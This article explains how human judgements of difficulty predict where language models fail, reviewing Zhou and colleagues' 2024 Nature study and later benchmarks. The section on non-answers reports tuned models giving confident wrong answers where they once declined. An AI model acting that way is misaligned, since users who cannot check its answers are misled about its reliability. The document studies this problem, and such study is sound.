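# Human judgements of task difficulty as a guide to where language models fail

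## What makes a task easy for a person or for a language model

Task difficulty is a measure of how likely someone is to fail at a task. People use it to judge what others can do, assuming for example that someone who can do calculus can also add. Many now make the same inference about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a typical case, in which a person who has seen a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

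Researchers have tested this inference on language models since 2024 and have mostly found that models err more often on tasks that people find hard. This finding does not justify leaving a model's answers to easy-looking tasks unchecked, as many users do.

### Why the inference works for people

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look very different. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) recounts that John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found this pattern in all of them. A single general factor accounts for around 40% of the differences between people on such tests. A brilliant engineer may still be unable to spell, but a person's skill at one task is a decent clue to their skill at another.

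Skills also build on one another, and in mathematics they do so quite strictly. Herzog, Grosche and colleagues (2026), in *The Moderating Role of Intelligence and Prior Knowledge*, give the example of children who must learn to count before they can reliably say which of two numbers is larger. Anyone who has reached calculus has therefore already learned addition. A language model's training does not require it to master addition before it is trained on calculus. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a program shows the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next word.

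Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind exams such as the GRE, expresses the human case in a formula. In the simplest version each test-taker has one number, an ability θ, and each question has one number, a difficulty b, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% when ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. Fuller versions of the model add parameters, such as one for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

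This simple version implies that the order of difficulty is the same for everybody. A better student has a better chance on every question, but no student has a better chance at the calculus question than at the addition question.

In the Rasch model, failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. A weak test-taker with ability 0 fails an easy question (difficulty −1) 27% of the time, while a strong one with ability 2 fails it 5% of the time, so a failure strongly suggests the weak test-taker. On a hard question (difficulty 3) they fail 95% and 73% of the time, so a failure hardly distinguishes them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about one another in roughly this way and then apply the same reasoning to AI, judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans. They call this human projection.

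It is unclear whether the formula fits a mixed group of people and AI systems. Even among people, exam designers look out for questions that break the common order, where two groups of equal overall ability have unequal chances on the same item. A question about cricket scores, for example, would put American students at a disadvantage. A language model differs far more from the usual test-taker than an American student does, and Dreyfuss and Raux note that researchers have not settled whether AI systems and tasks fit a single ranking. It is therefore useful to distinguish human difficulty, which is how likely people are to fail a task, from model difficulty, which is how likely a given language model is to fail it.

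### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of human difficulty is the share of people who fail. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, and gave them to adults online. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of wrong answers, which averaged 30% and ranged from 0% to 92%. This measure is based on real attempts, but it depends on who makes them. Adults who left school long ago will find trigonometry harder than students who covered it last week. The measure is also noisy in small samples. Dreyfuss and Raux had about 41 answers per question on average, so a question that 30% of people would get wrong can easily show a failure rate anywhere between 16% and 44%.

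Researchers can also measure expected failure by asking people to estimate what share of others would fail a task. These estimates take little effort to collect and can cover tasks that no large group has tried, but they are wrong where people misjudge each other.

The third measure, working time, is how long the task takes a person who can do it. It suits jobs such as fixing a bug in a program, where nearly every qualified person eventually succeeds and a pass rate would give little information about difficulty.

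These measures can disagree badly. *ARC-AGI-2* is a set of novel reasoning puzzles that AI researchers use as a test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. The puzzles are easy by working time, but by failure rate (38%) they are harder than the average TIMSS question was for Dreyfuss and Raux's adults, though the two groups are not strictly comparable. Putting five hundred paper files in alphabetical order takes an afternoon, but almost nobody fails at it. Someone who reports that a model failed "a task that is easy for humans" may mean any of these things.

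A user deciding whether to give a job to a chatbot judges it by its perceived difficulty, meaning how hard the task looks before anyone has attempted it. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, to also cover how accurate a group of people is and how confident they feel. In its small check on ten images from a public dataset, three images with equal accuracy drew very different levels of confidence, and an image classifier had low confidence on two images about which people felt fairly sure. This is thin evidence, but the paper also cites earlier delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues, who found that people's sense of a task's difficulty differed from its actual difficulty.

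Difficulty for models is easier to measure in principle than difficulty for people, because a researcher can put the same question to one or many models as often as the budget allows. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems by fitting an item response model to language models' right and wrong answers, then compared the estimates with human ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.34, so the human ratings were only a weak guide to where the models would fail.

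### Hard problems easy, easy problems hard

A much older view in AI research is that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The idea is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move like a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so people do them without effort and assume they are simple, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

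*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but could not draw the boxes until the 2010s.

Such pairs are vivid but hand-picked. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the rule, and that it looks true because of which tasks people discuss. Tasks that are easy for both people and AI, like noughts and crosses, bore researchers, and they make little progress on tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

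This selection can make unrelated difficulties look strongly related. Suppose 100 tasks are easy for both people and AI, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for AI. Across all 400 tasks, human difficulty is unrelated to AI difficulty. If we leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 show a perfect reversal, in which every task that is hard for people is easy for AI and every task that is easy for people is hard for AI.

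Any correlation between human and model difficulty, including the 0.34 in *RIDE*, depends on the choice of tasks. Competition problems are nearly all hard by ordinary standards, and a correlation within a narrow range of difficulty is usually weaker than one that runs from simple sums to olympiad geometry. The low figure therefore does not show that human difficulty would be a poor guide to model difficulty over the whole range of things people ask a chatbot. Even a high correlation over a wide range is little help in predicting how a model will do on two particular tasks that look equally easy.

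### The jagged frontier

The now common name for the mismatch, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from management research. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced it in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first reported in 2023 and published in a journal in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier is the boundary of what AI can do. It is jagged because AI can do some tasks that are hard for people but can't do some that are easy, so two tasks that people perceive as equally difficult can lie on opposite sides of it.

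The consultants worked either alone or with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Another group took on a business problem that the designers had chosen because it lay outside the frontier. Of those who worked alone, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short lesson in how to prompt it. But scores for the coherence of the answers rose, from 5.86 without GPT-4 to 6.90 with it and 7.33 with the lesson as well.

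Researchers use "reliance" for acting on a model's output or handing it a task, and "overreliance" for doing so where the model is wrong. The consultants overrelied on the model in their own field, on a kind of work they knew well. This finding comes from one problem, chosen for its awkwardness, so it doesn't show how often overreliance happens in a normal week. The models of 2026 are also far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes AI capabilities as "jagged", and gives the example of simple errors derailing systems in the middle of long projects.

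A language model's uneven performance is a problem mainly because it is hard to see from outside. A colleague with a known weakness is easier to work with. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic treatment of the problem, argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task and users cannot tell where it is unreliable. A small change in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

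### Two models with the same score

An average can leave out a lot. In an invented example, a researcher sorts 100 tasks by human difficulty into five bands of 20. Two models each attempt all the tasks, and each gets 70 right.

| Band of human difficulty | Model A, right out of 20 | Model B, right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 | 10 |
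| Total | 70 | 70 |

Human judgements of difficulty predict errors in both models. Neither model does better on a harder band than on an easier one, and B's scores fall in a perfectly straight line, so a chart of the band averages would make B look more predictable.

Suppose a user trusts the model on the two easiest bands and checks everything else. With A, the user accepts 40 answers without checking them, and all 40 are right. With B, 6 of the 40 are wrong, and the user misses all 6.

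A comes close to perfect difficulty concordance, which means succeeding on every task below some level of human difficulty and failing on every task above it. The first three bands are a safe region for A, meaning that it almost never errs there, while B has no such region. B's easy bands could still be safe if people reliably caught its errors there, but that depends on the people and on whether they check. B solves half of the hardest tasks and A solves none, so a user who can easily check answers might well prefer B.

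A better statistic does not solve the problem. Correlating difficulty with success task by task, instead of band by band, gives −0.77 for A and −0.31 for B, which ranks them correctly. But a third model that got 19, 19, 19, 13 and 0 right, again 70 in all, would have a correlation of −0.68, not far from A's, and would still get one easy task in twenty wrong. That error rate is fine for spell-checking a shopping list but not for reading drug doses off a chart.

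Vafa and colleagues make a related point about how to score models. Benchmarks usually weight the questions the same way for every model, and on that basis A and B tie. But real users choose questions they believe the model can answer. If they ask only from the two easiest bands, A scores 100% and B scores 85%.

A more capable model can make more errors in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But its user may well conclude that it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems, while the user of the first model learns to give it only arithmetic. The second model then has the higher error rate.

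A user cannot build a table like the one above from a short trial in a chat window. Even after forty correct answers in a row, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim that a model fails on fewer than one easy task in a hundred, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 such tasks without a mistake.

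## A test of 32 language models on tasks of graded human difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024) tested 32 models on thousands of tasks each. The team, based mainly at the Universitat Politècnica de València, graded the questions by how hard people expected them to be and looked at where on that scale each model failed. The newest models in the study date from mid-2023, so the results describe an earlier generation. But the study followed three families of models as their makers enlarged and tuned them, so it shows how the pattern of errors changed.

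### Models, questions and answers

The test covered ten models from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family, made by an open research collaboration called BigScience. The smallest model, GPT-3 ada, has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and the largest BLOOM model has 176 billion.

Seventeen of the 32 models were "raw", meaning they had only learned to predict the next word. The other fifteen were "shaped up", meaning their makers had trained them further to follow instructions. This often involved human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Nine of the shaped-up models, six BLOOM and three LLaMA, had a raw version of the same size and with the same initial training. Comparing these pairs separates the effect of the further training from the effect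 of size.

The questions came in five sets.

| Task set | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Sample question | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50% |
| City geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
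| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Text transformations | 730 | Length of the texts and amount of editing | Pick out the domain of an email address | 39% |

The sums had up to 100 digits and the anagrams had 3 to 20 letters. The science set mixed basic multiple-choice questions with graduate-level ones in biology, physics and chemistry. The transformations were closest to office work and included putting a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order and shifting the times on a conference agenda.

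The researchers gave every model each question in 15 phrasings, drawn from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so a program used simple rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses are refusals, replies such as "I don't know" and any other text that does not amount to an answer.

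### From carries to expected failure

Zhou and colleagues ran a survey to put different tasks, such as solving a seven-letter anagram and doing a sum with seven carries, on a common scale of difficulty. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and recorded both how hard the questions seemed to them and how hard they actually were. For each set of questions, they kept the measure of difficulty that best matched the participants' expectations. They then fitted a curve to convert that measure into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people the participants expected to fail.

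The curve is logistic, the same S-shape as in item response theory. For addition, the published sample scores are enough to recover it. The sum 24427 + 7120 needs one carry and scores 35.25. A longer sum with three carries scores 65.04, and one with nine carries scores 98.67. All three points lie on the curve

expected failure = 100 / (1 + e^(1.22 − 0.614c))

where c is the number of carries. A sum without any carries comes out at about 23. Adding 3913 and 92 takes two carries, so it comes out at about 50.

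That score is strange for a sum most adults could do on paper, and it shows how rough the scale is. The scale counts only carries, so 3913 + 92 gets the same score as a sum of two fifty-digit numbers that needs only two carries. Zhou and colleagues advise caution in reading the values, especially small differences between them.

"Easy" also means something weaker here than in ordinary speech. The easiest sums score 23 and the shortest anagrams 18, so participants expected roughly one person in five to fail even those. The city questions score much higher. The question about Toronto, a well-known city, scores 92, so most people would probably get even the easier city questions wrong. A model's failure on those is therefore much less surprising than its failure on a short sum.

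### Difficulty concordance

To see where each model failed, Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions in each set by difficulty, split them into 30 equal groups and calculated the share of right answers in each group. From these scores they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how consistently scores fall as difficulty rises, and difficulty concordance, which measures how closely the scores resemble a step from success to failure.

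The two statistics can disagree, as in this invented example with five groups instead of 30.

| Difficulty group | Model C, right answers | Model D, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 99% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 45% |
| 5 (hardest) | 0% | 40% |

Models C and D both average 50%, and both have a rank correlation of −1 between difficulty and score, because each harder group has a lower score than the one before. But a user can leave groups 1 and 2 to C almost without checking, while no group can safely be left to D.

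Concordance reflects this difference because it depends on how steeply the scores fall. Some of the same researchers introduced the metric in 2021 as "generality". It applies to curves of any shape, but when scores follow a falling logistic curve, it equals the steepest slope. C and D both come very close to such a curve. If difficulty runs from 0 to 1, the steepest slope is about 5.7 for C and 0.25 for D. Zhou and colleagues convert a slope x into a score out of 100 with the formula 100x / (x + 1), which gives C about 85 and D 20. A curve that falls in a single step has an infinite slope and scores 100.

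High concordance does not make a model good. A model that answered the easiest 5% of questions correctly and failed the rest would score 100 for concordance. Concordance can also fall when a model improves. Suppose an old model gets 80% of easy questions right, 50% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, and its successor gets 82%, 75% and 60%. The successor is better at every level, but its accuracy drops less as difficulty rises, so its concordance is lower. Difficulty is then a weaker guide to which answers to check, even though there are fewer errors.

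### Gains on hard questions and errors on easy ones

All the models were correct less often on questions that people judged harder. The correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition, so people's expectations were a useful guide to where errors would be common. Larger and more heavily tuned models got more answers right overall, but GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo came mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

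The LLaMA models were weaker on the easiest questions, where none of them got 60% right once lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science set were discounted. Across the three families, Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty in which the models were reliably correct.

The one exception they name is GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the science questions from the easiest up to medium difficulty. The basic questions in that set come from OpenBookQA, a collection that has been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them. The science set is also the one where the models only had to choose among given answers. Still, the result shows that a 2023 model could have a safe region on at least one kind of question.

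Addition shows why errors on easy questions are particularly harmful. Early models could not solve 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic and their errors did little harm. Later models could often add 50-digit numbers, and people began to use them as calculators. A user who has seen a model do that will not think to check a four-digit sum. The model may then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and "3913 + 92 =" right, which makes the weakness even harder to identify.

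Zhou and colleagues measured this sensitivity to wording with a statistic called prompting stability. It averages the probability that a right answer stays right under another phrasing and the probability that an answer that was not right stays not right. Shaped-up models were clearly more stable than raw ones. Some raw models could do easy tasks only if the wording was carefully chosen, so part of the early models' weakness was that people had to find the right way to ask. The shaped-up models still had some instability at all levels of difficulty. Some phrasings also raised scores on hard questions while lowering them on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing because it worked on a hard problem could get more errors on simple ones.

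In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might diminish over time. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, presents the study as evidence against this prediction. That is fair for the years the study covers, but its series ends in mid-2023, which is a short time in which to judge a forecast that gave no date.

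### Non-answers give way to wrong answers

The other large change was in what models did when they could not answer correctly. Raw models often produced text that nobody could read as an answer. Tuned models nearly always answered, and tended to give a plausible wrong answer when they could not give a right one. In the GPT family, the share of avoidant responses fell sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. Right answers replaced many of the avoidant responses, but wrong answers replaced a good deal of them too. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, though less.

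Part of the shift came from size alone. Zhou and colleagues plotted the models against the computing used to train them, a proxy for model size and quantity of data together. Among raw models, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with scale. Wrong answers also rose steeply as a share of everything the models failed to get right. The researchers called a high value of this second share "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

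People usually decline to answer more often as questions get harder, but the models mostly did not. Avoidance rose with difficulty only in a few places, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, city geography and science, and the correlations were weak. A model that always declined hard questions would at least do no harm on them, but these models were no safer at the hard end of the scale than at the easy end. The one encouraging sign was that when tuned models did not answer, they more often admitted that they did not know. The researchers judged this too patchy to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

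José Hernández-Orallo, the paper's senior author, described the outcome to Nature as "more correct, but also more incorrect." Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* repeats the quote.

### Did the models become less reliable?

The paper's title states that larger and more instructable models become less reliable, while the abstract states only that they "may have become" less reliable. Whether even the weaker claim is right depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

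Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an old model gets 20 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while its successor gets 55 right, avoids 5 and gets 40 wrong. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes matches what Zhou and colleagues found. Accuracy rises from 20% to 55%, and accuracy on the questions each model answered rises from 40% to 58%. But "prudence", the paper's name for the share of responses that are not wrong, falls from 70% to 60%. Wrong answers also rise from 38% to 89% of failures, which include avoided questions.

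A user choosing between the two has to decide how heavily to penalize errors. If a right answer earns one point, a non-answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the old model scores 20 − 30λ and the successor 55 − 40λ, so the old one wins only if λ is above 3.5. With a penalty that large, both totals are far below zero, and a user who could not check the answers would do better to use neither model.

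More generally, the old model can be both worth using and better than its successor only if the extra questions the successor attempts yield fewer right answers per wrong one than the questions the old model already attempted. The summary figures are not enough to tell whether this was true of any pair of real models, and the answer could easily differ between addition and city geography. The increase in wrong answers is a real loss for someone who uses a model unchecked where errors are very serious, such as in dosing patients, but probably not for someone drafting an email.

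The prudence scores of the old models may give them too much credit. A raw model that receives "Add 3913 and 92" may continue with a list of further exercises, because such text often continues that way. The scoring treats this as avoidance, so it counts towards prudence. The failure is harmless in the sense that no user will mistake the list for the sum, but the model did not hold back because it was unsure, and such output is hardly a sign of reliability.

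Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and adjust to. On that definition the evidence is mixed. They report that tuned ("shaped-up") models were more accurate than raw ones and more stable across phrasings, but that their correct answers matched human difficulty less closely and they gave wrong answers more often. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for automated scientific analysis, includes the same data as a test case and weights each model family equally, so that the twelve BLOOM models do not dominate the average. The same four differences appear. The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper refers to the two on which the tuned models did worse.

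Later studies have also found reliability falling or lagging as models improve, but they measure other things and so don't confirm what Zhou and colleagues found about difficulty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that in long answers made up of many factual claims, larger models start with fewer gaps in their knowledge but lose accuracy faster as the answer goes on. *Key Findings*, from a Princeton project that tracks AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), shows accuracy climbing steadily over 24 months of model releases, while reliability, which there includes getting the same result each time, improved only slightly.

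### Limits and outside comments

Science Media Centre Spain, in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), asked four outside experts for reactions on the day the study was published. All four accepted the main result, and Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the study rigorous. Most of their objections were about the age of the models and the choice of tasks.

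Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, noted that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which OpenAI and Meta had built much like their predecessors. He did not expect the same of OpenAI's o1, which had appeared two weeks earlier and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. He tried the paper's sample questions on o1-preview by hand and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

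Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams, additions and questions about the distances between cities are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for such tasks. His objection bears more on how large the problem is than on whether it exists. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, so unscrambling a word tests an unusual weakness. Zhou and colleagues chose such tasks partly because their difficulty is easy to grade, and they included text transformations to cover more realistic work. GPT and LLaMA models also failed on some of the easiest transformations.

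The paper lists several limits. Most participants were not experts, which pushes difficulty scores up, since the general public cannot answer graduate chemistry questions at all. The researchers wanted one population for all five sets so that the scores would be comparable, but a chemist deciding whether to trust a model on chemistry has a very different sense of what is easy. They also did not know how often real users write each of the 15 phrasings, and they left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning. For the addition set, this last omission probably matters most, because a model that can run a short program does not need to guess at a 100-digit sum.

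To address newer models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a document of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". Based on the curve that fits the paper's sample anagrams, the expected human failure rate is about 99% for the first puzzle and about 32% for the second. In other examples, o1 models worked for 50 to 140 seconds on some of the hardest 1% of questions and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

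The researchers call these examples anecdotal. They picked the pairs to show that each failure can still happen, so the pairs don't show how often it does. Haya Coll's hand test could not measure the failure rate either. Both could be right, since o1-preview could fail less often than GPT-4 and still fail on "yummy". The examples don't fully support the press release's statement that the problems "remain problematic" for the newer models.

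### Later models

Nobody appears to have rerun the five task sets on the models of 2025 or 2026. The closest systematic study, *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), instead uses ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of them, it has the share of students who answered wrongly, based on hundreds of thousands of test-takers. These are actual failure rates, unlike the expected failure measured in the earlier survey.

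Each model answered in two ways, once almost immediately and once after a long stretch of reasoning. Without reasoning, even the strongest models did badly, with GPT-5.1 scoring 8.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 13.3%. With reasoning, they scored 93.2% and 87.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, which leaves few errors for human difficulty to predict. Students' error rates accounted for 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy without reasoning, and 18% with it.

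The relationship also depended on how strong the model was. In weaker models with reasoning switched on, error rates rose roughly in step with the students' error rates. In the strongest models, they rose much less steeply and were lower than the students' at all levels of difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) similarly reports that human difficulty labels predict a model's failures less well as its reasoning improves.

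Park and colleagues found that models with similar scores can fail in different places. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had comparable accuracy with reasoning on. In Sonnet 4.5, reasoning had mostly removed cases where the model did worse than the students on the hardest questions, while in Sonnet 4 it had helped slightly more on the easier ones. Reasoning also introduced some errors. Of 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 11 right when it answered immediately and wrong when it reasoned first. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the number was 4.

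These results support half of what Zhou and colleagues found, that models still tend to make more errors on questions people find hard and that an overall score does not show where those errors fall. They do not cover the other half, about very easy questions, because the exam's error rates are public only for questions worth three or four points, not those worth two. The remaining "easy" tier includes questions that as many as half of the students failed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) covers simpler tasks and reports that models with reasoning solved famous puzzles but tended to fail trivial versions of them.

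Sensitivity to wording has decreased but not disappeared, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues described. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model. Larger models answered more consistently across paraphrases, and reasoning improved consistency further, but answers still changed often. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), newer models were generally less affected by subtle changes to a prompt. Even GPT-5, the most consistent of them, scored 18.3% lower under a stricter test that used varied versions of each prompt.

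### Training models to decline

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from developers' aims, and they do not conclude that larger or tuned models must be worse. Developers added harder material to the training data, which may have crowded out simple examples, and human feedback usually penalised answers that hedged. Some developers had explicitly set out to build models that were never evasive.

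They propose that developers collect large sets of human judgements, both of how hard questions are and of whether a model's answers are right, and build them into the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Training would then reward a model for failing only where people expect failure and for avoiding wrong answers that people accept as right. Developers could also use the same data to train other AI systems as supervisors. For medicine and other critical areas, they suggest models that can decline to answer a question.

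Rewarding concordance directly could make a model worse at hard subjects such as graduate chemistry. A model can move closer to a step by getting better at easy questions or by getting worse at hard ones, and getting worse is much easier. Most later work has instead rewarded models for declining when they are likely to be wrong, which avoids this problem.

Moros-Daval, one of the paper's authors, describes such work in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025). The method estimates how confident the model is in its answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%. The right threshold depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above λ / (1 + λ). A threshold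 of 80% therefore suits a user for whom a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Moros-Daval adds to the usual method a check of how difficult humans find the questions the model declines, because a model that raises its average by refusing trivial questions would be of little use.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the penalty into training instead. With λ set to 10, the model learned to decline about a third of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A version trained without any penalty solved 75.2% of those problems. Declining was still the better choice under the λ = 10 rule, because the penalties for the 24.8% of wrong answers would have been more than three times the credit for the right ones. But a student using the model for homework would miss many correct solutions. A model trained with λ set to 1 gave up far fewer, and the penalty-free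 version could solve only a third of the problems that the λ = 1 model declined. The right amount of avoidance depends on how serious an error is for the person asking.

Common benchmarks encourage models to guess. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) points out that four of the best-known tests give no credit for declining to answer, so a model that guesses on a four-option question scores a quarter of a point on average, while one that admits ignorance scores nothing. Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

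Some developers have nevertheless brought avoidance back. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight current models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra each abstained on at most 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's Astra on 63%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining became the only good response. Abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two of the eight models.

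## Elementary tasks that models of 2025 and 2026 still get wrong

Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of easy questions that their models reliably answered correctly, but those models dated from 2023 or earlier. Models have since reached gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models still sometimes fail tasks people consider simple. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, released a test of these tasks on 24 November 2026 and ran it on 18 models, including the strongest then available.

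### Writing an exam of easy questions

The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. To design an easy counterpart, Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts showing a newly released model making an elementary mistake. They expanded these into 500 pilot prompts. A single prompt often needed several skills at once, so they sorted the prompts into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, identifying colours and doing basic arithmetic.

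They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested a single skill. Reviewers kept a seed only if it was simple to explain, people could solve it with common sense or ordinary perception, a leading model's failure on it would look absurd, and a model had already failed it. In May and June 2026 the team ran each candidate four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped any seed that all five got right every time. This left 321 seeds.

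The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four and covers 20 of the skills. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a family as one seed plus three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One seed shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

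Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 prompt families include an image and 57 are text only. The team has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues gave each model each prompt six times, without web search or code execution. They report three main scores.

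| Score | What the model has to do | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Answer a prompt correctly in a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Solve a family at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| Family pass⁴ | Answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in all | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Kelly and colleagues use family pass@4 to measure what a model can do and family pass⁴ to measure what users can count on. They call the difference the Family Reliability Gap, which ranges from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

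OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter measure, family pass⁴. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass⁴ and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it also solved nearly every family at least once.

A family counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would solve about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), but the actual figure is 85.8%. The same calculation for Astra gives 70%, against an actual 92.4%. The errors therefore seem to be concentrated in certain families.

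The top models do much better than the calculation predicts, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. If all the errors fell in the 14% of families that the top five did not complete, these models would get about one answer in five wrong in those families. The real errors are less concentrated, but their distribution is much closer to this than to an even spread.

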